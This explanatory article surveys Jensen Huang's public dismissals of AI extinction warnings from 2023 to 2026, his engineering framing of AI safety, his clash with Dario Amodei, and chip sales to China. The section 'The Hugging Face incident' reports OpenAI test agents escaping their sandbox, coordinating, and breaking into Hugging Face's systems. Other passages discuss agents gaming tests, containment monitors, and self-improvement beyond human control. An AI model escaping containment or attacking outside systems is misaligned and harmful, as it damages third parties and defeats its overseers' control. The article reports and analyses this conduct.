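# Jensen Huang's rejection of AI extinction warnings

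## What Jensen Huang has said about AI doom since 2023

Jensen Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips that run AI systems. He is an electrical engineer, born in Taiwan in 1963, who started Nvidia with two partners in 1993. He has led it ever since, except for less than two weeks in November 2026, when he resigned and the board reinstated him. He is among the most prominent people in the industry to deny that AI threatens human survival.

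Nvidia began by making graphics chips for video games. A graphics processing unit, or GPU, splits a mathematical problem into many small pieces and works on them at the same time. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, at the University of Toronto, used two of Nvidia's gaming cards to train a neural network that made a breakthrough in image recognition, and AI researchers then built their tools around the company's hardware. The journalist Stephen Witt, who wrote a history of Nvidia, said in WNYC Studios' *Why the Tech Giant Nvidia May Own the Future* that without the company the field would be about ten years behind. Many developers now use a rival chip made by Google, but the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *The Man Behind the World's Most Coveted Microchip* (2025) put the share of AI tools running on Nvidia hardware at 80 to 90 per cent. Nvidia's market value was $1.73 trillion in February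 2024 and, according to The Express (2026), roughly $5 trillion by June 2026.

Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) called Huang's comments on AI "highly influential" among investors. His influence in Washington is more recent. In April 2025, Witt described him as a man with no visible politics who had stayed away from Donald Trump's inauguration and, as far as Witt could tell, had never made a political donation. By December, Witt told Lichtenberg (2025), in *'The rocket ship keeps going off'*, that Huang had become "a real advisor" to the president. In a conversation published by the Hoover Institution (2026), Witt counted seven public appearances with Trump in a year, and credited Huang with getting what he wanted on chip sales to China, tariffs on Taiwanese goods and visas for engineers. Trump also rejects AI doom, and Hong (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest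 foil*, reported that he phoned Huang in the middle of a presentation to call the idea "a hoax". While Huang was absent from the job that November, Trump called him twice, and Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return, according to Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*.

In debates about AI risk, a person's p(doom) is the probability they give to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Some people count only extinction while others include a permanent loss of human control, and only some set a time limit, so two people who quote the same figure may disagree. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Huang did not sign it. The signatories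 included Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern neural networks, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who head two frontier labs (companies that train the most capable models) that are now large customers of Nvidia.

Huang's public remarks address three warnings that news reports often treat as one. The first is that AI will cause human extinction, and the second is that it will destroy a large share of jobs. The third concerns what he calls "God AI", a system that fully understands human language, molecules and so on. Rejecting one of these warnings doesn't require rejecting the others, since AI could take most paid work without killing anybody, and it could do catastrophic harm without being close to omniscient.

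Huang himself mixes warnings of extinction with other worries about AI. On the technology podcast *No Priors* in January 2026, he moved from jobs to God AI to the "doomer narrative", using a disparaging label for people who warn of AI catastrophe. PC Gamer noted that this complaint came right after the words "I guess someday we will have God AI". TechRadar's *'Don't be a doomer'* reported his narrower claim that no researcher now has any reasonable ability to build such a system. Headlines blur the distinction between these worries further. In April 2026 he complained of technology executives with a "God complex". The National's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang blames CEOs with 'God complex' for AI stigma* (2026) took this as a remark about hysteria over AI in general, while Ma (2026), in *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'*, tied it both to "apocalypse warnings" and to shortages of critical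 workers.

### The early remarks: Witt's interviews and Dubai

In his earliest remark on record, Huang proposed a limit on AI rather than dismissing the warnings. "No AI should be able to learn without a human in the loop," he said in a 2023 interview. *Book review*, an essay on Witt's history posted to the forum LessWrong, called the remark "a ray of hope". Taken literally, the rule would stop an AI system from training itself or a successor unattended, one of the situations that people who fear extinction worry about most. The reviewer guessed that Huang would either come to see the problem as real or find the rule unenforceable and look for a better one.

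Witt interviewed Huang for a *New Yorker* profile that appeared in late 2023 and for his book, *The Thinking Machine*, published in April 2025. Witt says he raised the dangers of AI in every interview. Huang brushed him off each time. According to a review of the book in Stuff, Huang regards the question of whether AI could destroy humanity as fear-mongering that gets in the way of progress. When a journalist asked whether he was an AI Robert Oppenheimer, Huang replied that he was not building bombs. He said of AI that "all it is doing is processing data".

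Witt pressed Huang by showing him a 1964 clip in which the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke talks about machines that may one day be smarter than people. Witt told WNYC Studios that Huang started screaming at him and said, with an expletive, that he had never read Clarke's books. According to Witt, Huang claims never to have read any science fiction. Clarke had been optimistic in the clip, which made the reaction stranger, and Witt said he didn't know why it had made Huang so angry.

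The only published account of the outburst is Witt's. He also told the Hoover Institution's audience that Huang screams at people as a matter of management style, so an outburst over AI risk is weak evidence of how much thought was behind it. It is also unclear whether extinction was the subject. In the radio interview, Witt reached the episode through a question about which jobs AI would eliminate ("All of them"). Russ Roberts, who hosted the later conversation, recalled the book's last interview as an argument about AI stealing jobs and making humans redundant, museum pieces like the Neanderthals. Witt was worried about all of these things, so it is impossible to tell which of them angered Huang.

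Witt interprets Huang's position by contrasting two ways of thinking about AI. The first treats AI as an economic tool, like electricity, which history suggests will make people richer. The second treats it as the next phase of biology, where new organisms have more than once wiped out much of earlier life. Witt says Huang firmly holds the first view and some of AI's other pioneers hold the second. He also says that Huang thinks Hinton is "crazy" and finds it as pointless to argue against AI as against agriculture or the industrial revolution. Those are Witt's paraphrases, and they go further than anything he quotes Huang as saying.

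The Dubai remarks are better documented because Huang made them on stage. On February 12, 2024, Omar Al Olama, the United Arab Emirates' minister for artificial intelligence, interviewed him before an audience of officials at the World Governments Summit. A Reuters report, carried by Lincoln Daily News as *Nvidia CEO Huang says countries must build sovereign AI infrastructure* (2024), paraphrased him as saying that fears about the dangers of AI are overblown and that other new technologies, such as cars and aviation, had been successfully regulated. The word "overblown" is the reporter's. iTnews Asia's *Nvidia CEO says countries must build sovereign AI infrastructure* quotes Huang at the greatest length. He said there are "some interests to scare people about this new technology", which make it seem mysterious so that others will do nothing about it and rely on them.

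Huang did not name the interests, but the setting partly explains the charge. He had come to urge every country to build its own AI infrastructure, which he called sovereign AI, and he told the audience that they could not allow other people to do it for them. On this account, fear keeps a government dependent on somebody else's AI, and the remedy is to build data centres, which Nvidia supplies. His reported words refer to dangers in general and do not single out extinction, although later summaries of his views sometimes add it.

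Accounts of the tone differ as well. The organisers' release, World Governments Summit's *Omar Al Olama interviews founder of NVIDIA* (2024), reported Huang as saying there is no room for fear of AI. Arab News' *New AI-led industrial revolution should be embraced* (2024) reported the milder view that new discoveries are always scary, so education and safety rules are needed. The second version fits better with the examples of cars and aviation, which became safe under heavy regulation.

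### The record from 2023 to late 2026

Huang's remarks about AI doom became more frequent after Dubai, and by September 2026 he was making them almost weekly. Slashdot's *CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Doomerism Has 'Done a Lot of Damage'* reports the main passage from *No Priors*. The remarks dated September 23 come from Scribner's *Enough predictions* (2026), published on the day of Huang's interview with the journalist and podcaster Ezra Klein. The July remarks come from Axios (2026), which interviewed him in Texas.

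| Date | Venue | His words | What he was rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Interview, quoted in *Book review* | "No AI should be able to learn without a human in the loop" | None of the three; he was proposing a safety rule |
| 2023 to early 2025 | Interviews with Witt, quoted in Stuff | "all it is doing is processing data" | Extinction and mass unemployment, mixed together |
| February 12, 2024 | World Governments Summit, Dubai, quoted by iTnews Asia | "some interests to scare people" | The dangers of AI in general |
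| June 2025 | VivaTech, Paris | Disagreed with "almost everything" Amodei says | Chiefly mass unemployment |
| January 2026 | *No Priors*, quoted by Slashdot | "end of the world narrative, science fiction narrative" | All three |
| April 2026 | *Memos to the President* podcast, reported by The National | "God complex" | Apocalypse warnings and their effect on the supply of workers |
| July 2026 | Axios interview | "complete nonsense" | Extinction and, in a separate sentence, the loss of half of American jobs |
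| September 2, 2026 | G20 event, North Carolina, quoted by Hong | "hypothetical, theoretical harm" | Regulation aimed at harms that have not happened |
| September 10, 2026 | Goldman Sachs conference, quoted by Axios | "the industry is getting ready to launch some products" | Alarm about cybersecurity |
| September 2026 | CBS News interview, quoted by Hong | "There is 0% chance" | The end of the world in 2030 |
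| September 23, 2026 | Klein interview, the same day's report by Scribner | "Enough predictions" | Predictions of doom |

In the autumn, Huang faced other troubles. On December 3, the Senate Banking Committee questioned him about export controls, the US government's limits on selling advanced chips abroad, and about the smuggling of Nvidia's chips into China. PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) listed diverted chips, national security and his relationship with Trump as the main topics. In the opening statements, reproduced in Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren called for reining in "unlimited development of artificial intelligence", then set general AI regulation aside and turned to the Chinese military. The September interviews remain the clearest source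 for Huang's view of extinction.

Much of what Huang says has changed little since Dubai. He compared AI to cars again in June 2026 and at the G20 event in September. In June he recalled that people once portrayed cars as killers of children and that society responded with sidewalks and crosswalks. Cars did kill people until rules and habits adapted, and Huang has accepted that AI needs safeguards too. The Express reported that he wanted some government regulation and safety standards, and he told CBS that safety was "paramount". He has also continued to question motives, referring to unnamed "interests" in 2024, companies hoping for regulations "to their advantage" in July 2026, and people with "ulterior reasons" in September. His complaint about science fiction goes back at least to Witt's clip.

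Huang became more certain, at least in public. "Overblown", if that is a fair paraphrase, leaves room for a smaller but real danger. As late as January 2026 he said it was "too simplistic" to dismiss either the pessimists or the optimists entirely. Six months later he called the idea of humanity's end complete nonsense, and two months after that he put a number on its likelihood. He also became more specific about whom he was criticizing. He named nobody in Dubai, but by September he was calling the "doomsday narratives" of Altman and Amodei irresponsible. CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings* (2026) reports that he also considered such predictions unscientific.

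It is harder to tell whether his private belief changed. In December 2025, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, introducing Witt's book, described Huang as seeing "zero risk" in developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. A month later, he told *No Priors* that neither side deserved outright dismissal. More likely, what changed was how much he was willing to say publicly while Washington was deciding what to do about the most advanced models. He had told Axios that he feared the administration might overcorrect.

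Huang spoke more strongly about safety over the same weeks. On September 28, days after the CBS interview, Nvidia launched software meant to keep AI agents (systems that carry out many steps towards a goal with little supervision) from doing more than their users authorize. In the press release, which Hong quotes, Huang said that AI's potential for society "will only be realized if we solve AI safety".

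## His argument that dangerous AI is an engineering problem

Huang gave his fullest account of AI safety in an interview with Ezra Klein, published on September 23, 2026. At Nvidia's headquarters in Santa Clara, Klein confronted him with the warnings then coming from inside OpenAI and Anthropic. Huang did not deny that AI systems could do damage, but he argued that the damage comes from familiar kinds of engineering faults, which companies can find and fix.

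Huang argues that an AI system is software with an objective and no will of its own. When it misbehaves, he blames its developers for failing either to contain it or to tell it which actions were off limits. He thinks labs should do far more testing, because it uncovers such faults, as it does in chip design. In his view, a company should hold back a product that isn't safe, and a lab that cannot contain its own experiments should close. He thinks AI that improves AI changes none of this, because computers have always helped engineers build better computers. If a company releases something dangerous anyway, he argues, existing law can punish it.

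### Software without a will

Huang objects to describing AI agents in human terms. *黄仁勋最新访谈*, a Chinese account of the interview by 冷眸 (2026), reports that when Klein described systems that work relentlessly towards a reward, Huang answered that persistence implies willpower, and that AI has only "electrical power". Huang added that operating systems have spawned processes, killed them and put them to sleep for decades without anyone mistaking a process for a person, and that calling a process an agent does not give it a personality.

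He has a point about the vocabulary, but the case for extinction risk doesn't depend on it. That case requires a system that pursues a goal and is too capable for people to stop, whether or not it has anything like a will. Huang's own account of intelligence includes pursuing a goal. He told Klein that intelligence consists of perception, reasoning and planning, and by planning he means working out a course of action towards a goal. 冷眸 also reports him saying that an agent with an incompletely defined goal will naturally look for the most direct path to it. People who fear a catastrophe describe the same mechanism in a more capable system, where the most direct path runs through something humans need.

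In *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what ‘AI wants’ means*, Cheung describes two mistakes. One is to assume that an agent won't go to such lengths over a stupid test because a human never would. The other is to reject the word "want" because the agent isn't human, asking nothing further. Huang comes close to the second mistake. Cheung would rather ask what goals a system has, meaning what its behaviour tends to bring about, and what it will do to reach them.

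One can accept Huang's description of AI without accepting his conclusion. In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, Archer (2026) rejects the language of rebellion but still holds that the systems pose risks.

### The Hugging Face incident

Much of the interview was about one case. *Agency and Agents* (Mollick, 2026) explains that AI companies test how dangerous their models could be as hackers by giving hacking challenges to versions without the usual guardrails. Each agent works in a sandbox, a closed environment with no connection to the internet or to the other agents. OpenAI put agents into such a test in May 2026. They got out, acted together and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Mollick dates the incident to July. OpenAI and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published fuller details at the end of August. Nvidia now owns Hugging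 Face, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut* (2026).

According to *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026), Huang saw two engineering problems in the incident. One was containment, because testers need to isolate their agents properly. The other was alignment, by which he meant making clear to an agent what it must not do while pursuing its goal.

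The facts fit this diagnosis fairly well. OpenAI had asked the agents to hack and had left off the guardrails, so explaining what they did doesn't require assuming they rebelled. Page (2026), in *What AI progress teaches us about human psychology*, takes the incident as a sign that misalignment is already a real challenge. Huang would presumably agree, since he brought up alignment himself.

The disagreement is over how reassuring it is to call dangerous AI an engineering problem. An engineering problem may have no known solution, just as a disease is a medical problem whether or not anyone has a cure. Many of the people who worry most about AI also treat the problem as largely technical. One of them, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, sets out in *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations* (2025) how engineers might solve the highest-stakes version of the alignment problem,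 and adds that its non-technical aspects are also crucial.

Huang's definition of alignment also understates the task. A list of forbidden methods protects people only from the methods that somebody thought to forbid. Attacking another company's servers is now an obvious method to forbid, but developers also have to anticipate less obvious ones, and a more capable agent can find more of them.

### Verification

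Huang offers his own industry as a model for making AI safe. He told Klein that Nvidia puts about 80 per cent of its effort into verification and 20 per cent into design, while most AI labs put 80 per cent into making their models more capable. He expects the labs to reverse that balance and said the computing power they use for evaluation could grow tenfold. He does not think this would slow progress. According to 董静 in *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决*, he said that an unsafe technology is not an advanced one, and he counts safety and evaluation as part of improving AI.

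In Huang's charitable account, the labs have put nearly everything into capability for more than a decade because they first had to make AI useful. Now that people use their products, he thinks the labs have to turn from research organizations into product companies, and that they have the engineers to do it.

The comparison with chips fails because there is no complete specification of good behaviour for an agent that writes software, uses websites and deals with strangers. Chip designers start from a specification that defines what the chip must output for every instruction. They simulate the design and treat any departure from the specification as a bug. Testers can put an agent into many situations and judge the results, but a pass covers only the situations they tried. Huang's remark about direct paths applies here too. If developers reward an agent for doing well on a test, the most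 direct path to a good score may be one they never intended.

Testing an agent can also be dangerous. A fault in a simulated chip harms nobody, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. Testing more capable agents more often will cause more incidents like this unless containment improves first.

His advice still has merit, because even incomplete tests catch faults, and a lab that moved effort from capability to testing would probably cause less ordinary harm. But a chipmaker that puts 80 per cent of its effort into testing gains a kind of assurance that an AI lab cannot yet get from the same share.

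### "Don't ship the product"

Klein asked what should happen if the labs don't know how to align their systems. "Don't ship the product," Huang replied. Klein pointed out that OpenAI had never released the system in question.

Huang then turned from the product to the laboratory, which he said should find the root cause of a fault, work out a solution and improve its process so that the fault doesn't recur. If a lab says that its models will always get out and damage the world, he said, "we have to shut the labs down". He promised the same for his own company if it ever lost control of what it was building. He had been milder in August, when he advised labs to pace themselves if they felt out of control, according to *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026).

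That leaves out the most likely case, a lab that contains its experiments most of the time. Such a lab can honestly say that it understands and has fixed its last failure, yet it may still have another. Society can absorb and learn from occasional failures in most products, but extinction warnings concern a failure that nobody would survive to learn from. In October Huang seemed to accept a stricter standard, which OpenAI had already failed to meet. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang wants 'no incidents' of AI cybersecurity* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he wanted no incidents at all, while insisting that the technology was "completely in our control".

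As Huang framed it, a shutdown depends on a lab admitting that it cannot contain its work, and no company has much reason to admit that. Klein pressed him on trusting the labs to police themselves.

Three weeks later, in London, Huang offered a way to enforce the rule. He would stop supplying chips to a customer building unsafe AI, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO says he would cut off buyers who build unsafe AI* (2026). Few people have more leverage over the labs, and OpenAI remains a large Nvidia customer. But Huang said Nvidia would first talk to any such customer, since its chips are general-purpose, and he gave no public test of what counts as unsafe.

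### The employees' letter

More than 1,300 employees of AI labs had by then signed a letter saying that each company was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own. They wanted the industry and society to be able to buy time for safeguards. When Klein raised the letter, Huang rejected its premise. "These are companies with agency," he said, according to TechSpot, adding that it was "completely in my ability" not to launch an unsafe product. He saw no reason why an AI lab could not hold back a dangerous product, as a carmaker can with a car it knows is dangerous. He also found it odd that companies should want relief from antitrust or product liability law before they could pace themselves.

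Huang is right that any lab can stop, but the signatories are worried about what happens after one does. A carmaker that withholds a dangerous car removes the danger, and doing so doesn't make its rivals' cars more dangerous. If the danger lies in where AI research as a whole is heading, a lab that stops alone loses customers and income while its rivals continue in the same direction. The obvious remedy is for the labs to slow down together, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI already face an antitrust lawsuit over an agreement to do that.

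Huang's remedy for dangerous AI is to develop it faster. Linford (2026), in *Nvidia's 'run fast' splits the AI industry*, reports that he urged companies in September to "run as fast as you can". He gave his reason in an undated conversation, reported in Goldman Sachs' *Nvidia CEO Huang urges faster AI development to make it safer*, saying that "safety requires technology".

His figures for the labs are hard to reconcile with this advice. Suppose a lab now spends 80 units of effort on capability and 20 on evaluation. If evaluation grows tenfold, to 200 units, and makes up 80 per cent of the total, capability gets the remaining 50. Work on capability would fall by more than a third, even though the lab's total effort had grown two and a half times. This is only a rough illustration, because one of Huang's figures referred to effort and the other to computing power. But a lab that took his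 advice on verification might slow down much as the letter's signatories want. Without that shift, going faster mostly means more work on capability, which by his own estimate takes up four-fifths of the labs' effort.

### Self-improvement and "God AI"

Many warnings rest on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which in turn builds better AI. Marichal (2026), in *Is Humanity an Engineering Problem?*, mentions a recent report in which 22 researchers, including two of the three so-called godfathers of AI, predict that large teams of autonomous agents will cause an "intelligence explosion". Huang told Klein that things have always worked this way. Software helps engineers design a computer, the new computer runs better software, and that software helps them design the next computer. An agent can likewise review how it did a task, store the most efficient method as a skill,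 and produce data for training the next model.

Huang accepted that this is happening now and that the cycle is getting faster. He answered that no business could put up with software that changed itself at any moment, so there must always be a release process, with testing between versions.

The history is accurate, but people were part of that loop. Engineers decided what each new computer should do, and a factory then took months to make it. The fear is about what happens as people drop out of the loop and each round gets shorter. A release process also protects customers more than it protects anyone from the lab's internal work, because a lab can use each unreleased model to build the next, many times over, before it ships anything. Huang's 2023 rule that no AI should learn without a human in the loop addresses this problem far better than his reply to Klein. He hasn't wholly dropped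 that rule. According to 董静, he said that Nvidia's computing power would never go to a system that no human had helped to evaluate.

Huang is also calm because, as he claimed in January 2026, nobody can yet build "God AI". He didn't want such a system either. TechRadar quotes him as calling a single monolithic system controlled by one company or country "super unhelpful".

Two months later he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI, or artificial general intelligence, had arrived. The term usually means AI with roughly the range of a capable person. By September TechSpot had run a headline saying he had declared it again, and he was telling Klein that people would soon be able to know everything and get anything done. These statements do not strictly contradict his January remark, because a system can match a person without being close to a god, but they make that remark much less reassuring.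 To escape human control, a system would only need to be better than people at a fairly small number of things, such as planning and breaking into computers, and Huang says that AI has already reached the human level in general.

### Liability and auditors

Roach (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'* that Huang made clear he does not oppose all regulation, and that by "distraction" he meant the present alarm. Headlines have portrayed him as against all regulation. He opposes new laws aimed at harms that have not happened. "I'm saying that we have lots of laws and regulations. Apply it," he told Klein. A company that ships an unsafe product can face civil claims and possibly criminal charges, and he thinks that prospect should make it careful.

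This is a reasonable position for most harms AI might cause. Liability law doesn't require legislators to predict the harm, and it leaves the precautions to the people who know the product. But it deters a company only up to the value of what the company can lose. A catastrophe that cost more than a lab was worth would bankrupt the lab and leave most of the damage unpaid, and after an extinction there would be no court to award damages. Huang told Klein that the liability for an escaped model would be "incredible", which is an argument for acting before a model escapes.

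Huxiu's *黄仁勋为什么对“AI末日论”如此鄙夷* (2026) reports that Huang proposed at the All-In Summit, a conference in California, that several independent bodies examine AI labs as accountants examine a company's books. He would direct this oversight at frontier labs with large amounts of computing power and leave ordinary developers alone. His view of outside oversight is close to that of the people he criticizes. Days earlier, Dario Amodei had committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, permanently, and the right to publish their findings, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

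Modelling AI audits on financial audits would require more new law than Huang seems to allow. Listed companies hire auditors because the law requires them to, and without a similar law, the lab most in need of an audit could decline one. Financial auditors also check accounts against a detailed public standard. AI has no such agreed standard, for the same reason it has no complete specification of good behaviour.

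### Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform

On September 28 Nvidia put Huang's view into practice with its Open Agent Safety Platform. SmokingJoe (2026) describes two parts of the platform in *Jensen Huang*, a summary of a CNBC interview posted on the forum Free Republic. OpenShell is an open-source framework for containing agents, and Sentry is a dedicated chip that monitors them. Together they are meant to act as a "force field" that controls in real time what an agent is permitted to do and what it can reach. Huang compared the idea to a web browser, which lets people run code from strangers' websites without giving that code access to the whole computer.

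The design follows from his diagnosis of the Hugging Face incident, since better control of what the agents could reach might have contained them. Putting the monitor on its own chip also makes sense, because an agent should find it harder to tamper with hardware it doesn't run on. The browser comparison is fair, but it also shows the limits of containment, since browser makers have worked on it for decades and still regularly patch flaws that let code escape.

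The platform does less for alignment. Somebody still has to decide what each agent may do, and an agent can cause harm without exceeding its permissions, as a bookkeeper with access to the accounts can. Labs can also choose not to install the platform. Nvidia has separately promised US$250 million over five years for AI safety research in Britain, some of which could go toward problems the platform doesn't address.

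## His dispute with Dario Amodei and the question of motives

Huang also argues about the people who warn of catastrophe, and since 2025 his main opponent has been Dario Amodei. Amodei moved from physics to biology and then to AI. He led the development of GPT-3 at OpenAI and left in December 2020 with several colleagues to found Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He and Huang first disagreed about chip sales and jobs, and later about whether AI could cause human extinction.

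### Three beliefs at VivaTech

At a press briefing in June 2025 at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, a questioner asked Huang about Amodei's recent forecast that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within five years. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO slams Anthropic's chief* reports that Amodei expected unemployment to jump to 20 per cent as a result. Huang said he "pretty much" disagreed with almost everything Amodei says (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything*). The question was about jobs, so his answer is poor evidence of what he thought then about extinction.

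Huang was fairly moderate about jobs. He expected AI to change everybody's work and make some jobs obsolete, but also to create many, because more productive companies hire more people. He was much harsher about Amodei, to whom he attributed three beliefs: that AI is so scary that only Anthropic should build it, so expensive that nobody else should, and so powerful that everyone will lose their jobs. "Don't do it in a dark room and tell me it's safe," Huang said, arguing that safe development happens in the open.

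Anthropic replied that Amodei had never claimed that only Anthropic could build safe and powerful AI. It said he had called for a national transparency standard for all AI developers, including his own company, and that he stood by his concerns about entry-level jobs. Amodei responded more sharply when the journalist Alex Kantrowitz asked him about the charge on a podcast that July, calling it "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard" and a "bad faith distortion", according to the transcript published by Singju Post.

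Huang exaggerated when he said that Amodei wants only Anthropic to build AI, but the claim had some basis. Amodei describes his strategy as a "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts a safety practice and encourages competitors to copy it. His main example is the responsible scaling policy, a company's public commitment to stricter precautions as its models grow more capable. Anthropic also publishes its research on how models work internally, even where secrecy would bring a commercial advantage. A company that wanted to be the only one building AI would be unlikely to do that. But Amodei left OpenAI because he considered its leaders insincere, and he told Kantrowitz that working for such people means "contributing to something bad". He plainly thinks some people are unfit to build this technology. OpenAI interpreted his position much as Huang did, and its spokesperson told Big Technology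 for *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025) that AI should benefit everyone, "not just those who say it's too risky for anyone but themselves".

There is less evidence that Amodei holds the belief about expense. He does think that better models need more computing power, which costs a great deal, but that doesn't imply a view about who should be allowed to build them. According to Big Technology, he told investors that Anthropic could build leading models at a tenth of the usual cost. On jobs, Amodei's warning was about half of entry-level office jobs, which is far fewer than everyone's. Huang added that the loss of jobs "explains why they should be the only company building it". That doesn't follow, because if AI were about to put everyone out of work, it would be as good a reason to stop Anthropic as to stop its competitors.

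Amodei also rejects the label of doomer. He told Kantrowitz that he knows the harm a delay in research can do because his father died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate rose from 50 to roughly 95 per cent within three or four years. He called arguments that AI cannot be made safe "gobbledygook". He had seen no evidence that AI was impossible to control, and thought control had improved with every model Anthropic released.

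That is close to what Huang told Ezra Klein fourteen months later. Unlike Huang, Amodei feared that safety work was falling behind. He said he would want to "slow down a lot" if models got a few years further ahead and developers still had only the alignment techniques of 2025. By September 2026 he was calling on the industry to slow down.

### Chips for China

The two companies had already clashed in May 2025, when Anthropic raised concerns about chip smuggling into China and Nvidia hit back, according to The American Bazaar. After the Kantrowitz podcast, an Nvidia spokesperson accused Amodei of "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source", that is, of seeking rules that would protect Anthropic from models anyone can download. Lichtenberg (2025) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* that Anthropic responded by restating its support for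 export controls. Amodei considers open source a "red herring" because nobody can read a language model the way a programmer reads source code.

In January 2026 the Trump administration was moving to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. At the World Economic Forum in Davos, Amodei called this "crazy" and "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026). In the rest of the sentence, quoted in eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026), the seller brags that Boeing made the casings. Amodei was mocking the argument that chip sales spread American influence by getting other countries to build on American technology, which he also disputed in a session reported by Analytics India Magazine (2026).

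Amodei sees export controls partly as a substitute for an international agreement. He told Kantrowitz that if models became far more capable than people's ability to control them, he would say that everyone, including China, should stop building them. He doubted that China would listen, which was one reason he preferred to restrict its access to chips.

Huang answered in April on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. When Patel repeated the line about North Korea and Boeing, Huang said that comparing AI to any of those things was "lunacy". Patel then suggested enriched uranium as a comparison, and Huang called that "a lousy analogy".

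He was right about the weapons, which have no other use, whereas a chip can run a hospital's software. Uranium is a fairer comparison, because it can fuel a power station or a bomb and governments restrict it for that reason. Huang objected that the same logic would apply to ordinary processors, memory chips and even electricity. Patel pointed out that the United States does restrict the equipment China needs to make the most advanced memory.

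Huang's case for selling chips to China doesn't depend on the analogy. He argues that China already makes millions of AI chips and has enough energy to make up for their older designs by using more of them. If America stays out of the market, he says, Chinese developers will write their software for chips made by Huawei, the Chinese technology company. Their models, which anyone can download, will spread through other countries and run best on Chinese hardware. He wants the United States to keep the newest chips, and the most chips, for itself. He also wants American and Chinese researchers to talk and to agree on what not to use AI for.

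Anthropic had just announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, and was holding back its release while companies repaired them. Patel argued that the companies had time to do so because an American lab had built such a model first, and that any extra computing power would help a Chinese lab build one sooner. Huang agreed that it would be "not good" if a Chinese company found the flaws first using Nvidia hardware. But when Patel asked him to acknowledge this as a potential downside of selling chips, he talked instead about the downside of giving up the market.

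The answer depends on whether Nvidia's chips would add to China's computing power or only replace Huawei's. Huang said that China has all the chips it needs and that Chinese customers would choose Nvidia's because they are better. These claims are compatible if "better" means easier to program, as he insisted, but he also conceded that the sales would supply computing power. Patel cited founders of Chinese AI companies who say a shortage of computing power holds them back. In July a White House official accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of building its Kimi model by training it on the output of Anthropic's models, a technique called distillation. The official said Moonshot had probably used Nvidia chips, according to Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026). If so, at least one leading Chinese lab still found Nvidia's chips useful.

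Huang told Patel that giving up China would hurt the United States "all for the benefit of one company". He presumably meant Anthropic, since he had earlier asked why Patel was so fixated on "that one company". But in AI, the American chip industry he was defending is largely Nvidia.

Nvidia has also invested in Anthropic. In November 2025 Nvidia and Microsoft announced plans to invest up to a combined $15 billion in it, and Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) described Nvidia as a major investor. When Patel mentioned a reported $10 billion from Nvidia, Huang didn't dispute the figure. He said he was "delighted to be an investor" and called Anthropic's existence "great for the world". His only regret was not investing earlier, as Google and Amazon had. Anthropic had used their chips in return, and Huang told Patel that it accounted for all the growth in those rival chips. So Huang profits when Anthropic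 does well, but he would profit more if it bought its computing power from Nvidia.

### The charges of 2026

In Stratechery's March 2026 *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing*, Huang talked about his frustration with the doomers' influence in Washington. When he complained of a "God complex" the following month, he was still being fairly generous, because he was accusing the people warning of an AI apocalypse of overconfidence rather than insincerity. Ma reported that he said they were trying to be helpful, and that they were "people who are like me, CEOs", who come to believe they know everything.

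By September Huang was alleging bad faith. At the Goldman Sachs conference he described the alarm about cybersecurity as marketing for products the industry was about to launch. "And what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked, according to Axios. Companies do sell this way, and an AI lab that sells protection against AI-assisted hacking benefits when customers fear it. But the flaws that Mythos found were real, and a company can profit from a real problem. Huang had told Patel that he expected a thriving industry of startups using AI to keep other AI secure. Eighteen days after the conference, Nvidia launched its own platform for containing agents.

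The theory also does not easily explain warnings from people who gain nothing from the sales. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic that week, wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt," and said that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His resignation is some evidence that he held this belief, though it doesn't make the belief true.

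Huang explained his suspicion most fully to CBS News. He said that claims about the end of the world made no sense to him coming from the people making them, "so they must be doing it for ulterior reasons" (Hong, 2026). In the same answer, he admitted that he didn't know what their motives were.

It is odd to build something you think might kill everyone, but Amodei had given a reason in 2025. He told Kantrowitz that one company stopping wouldn't stop its competitors or hostile governments, so the best he can do is stay in the race and speed up work on safety. That conclusion is convenient for somebody who runs an AI company, and it may be wrong, but it is a possible reason other than the hidden ones Huang inferred.

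He also made a more specific charge, telling CBS that the labs were "actually not asking for more laws" but "asking to be relieved of the laws we do have". He named antitrust and product liability law when he spoke to Klein.

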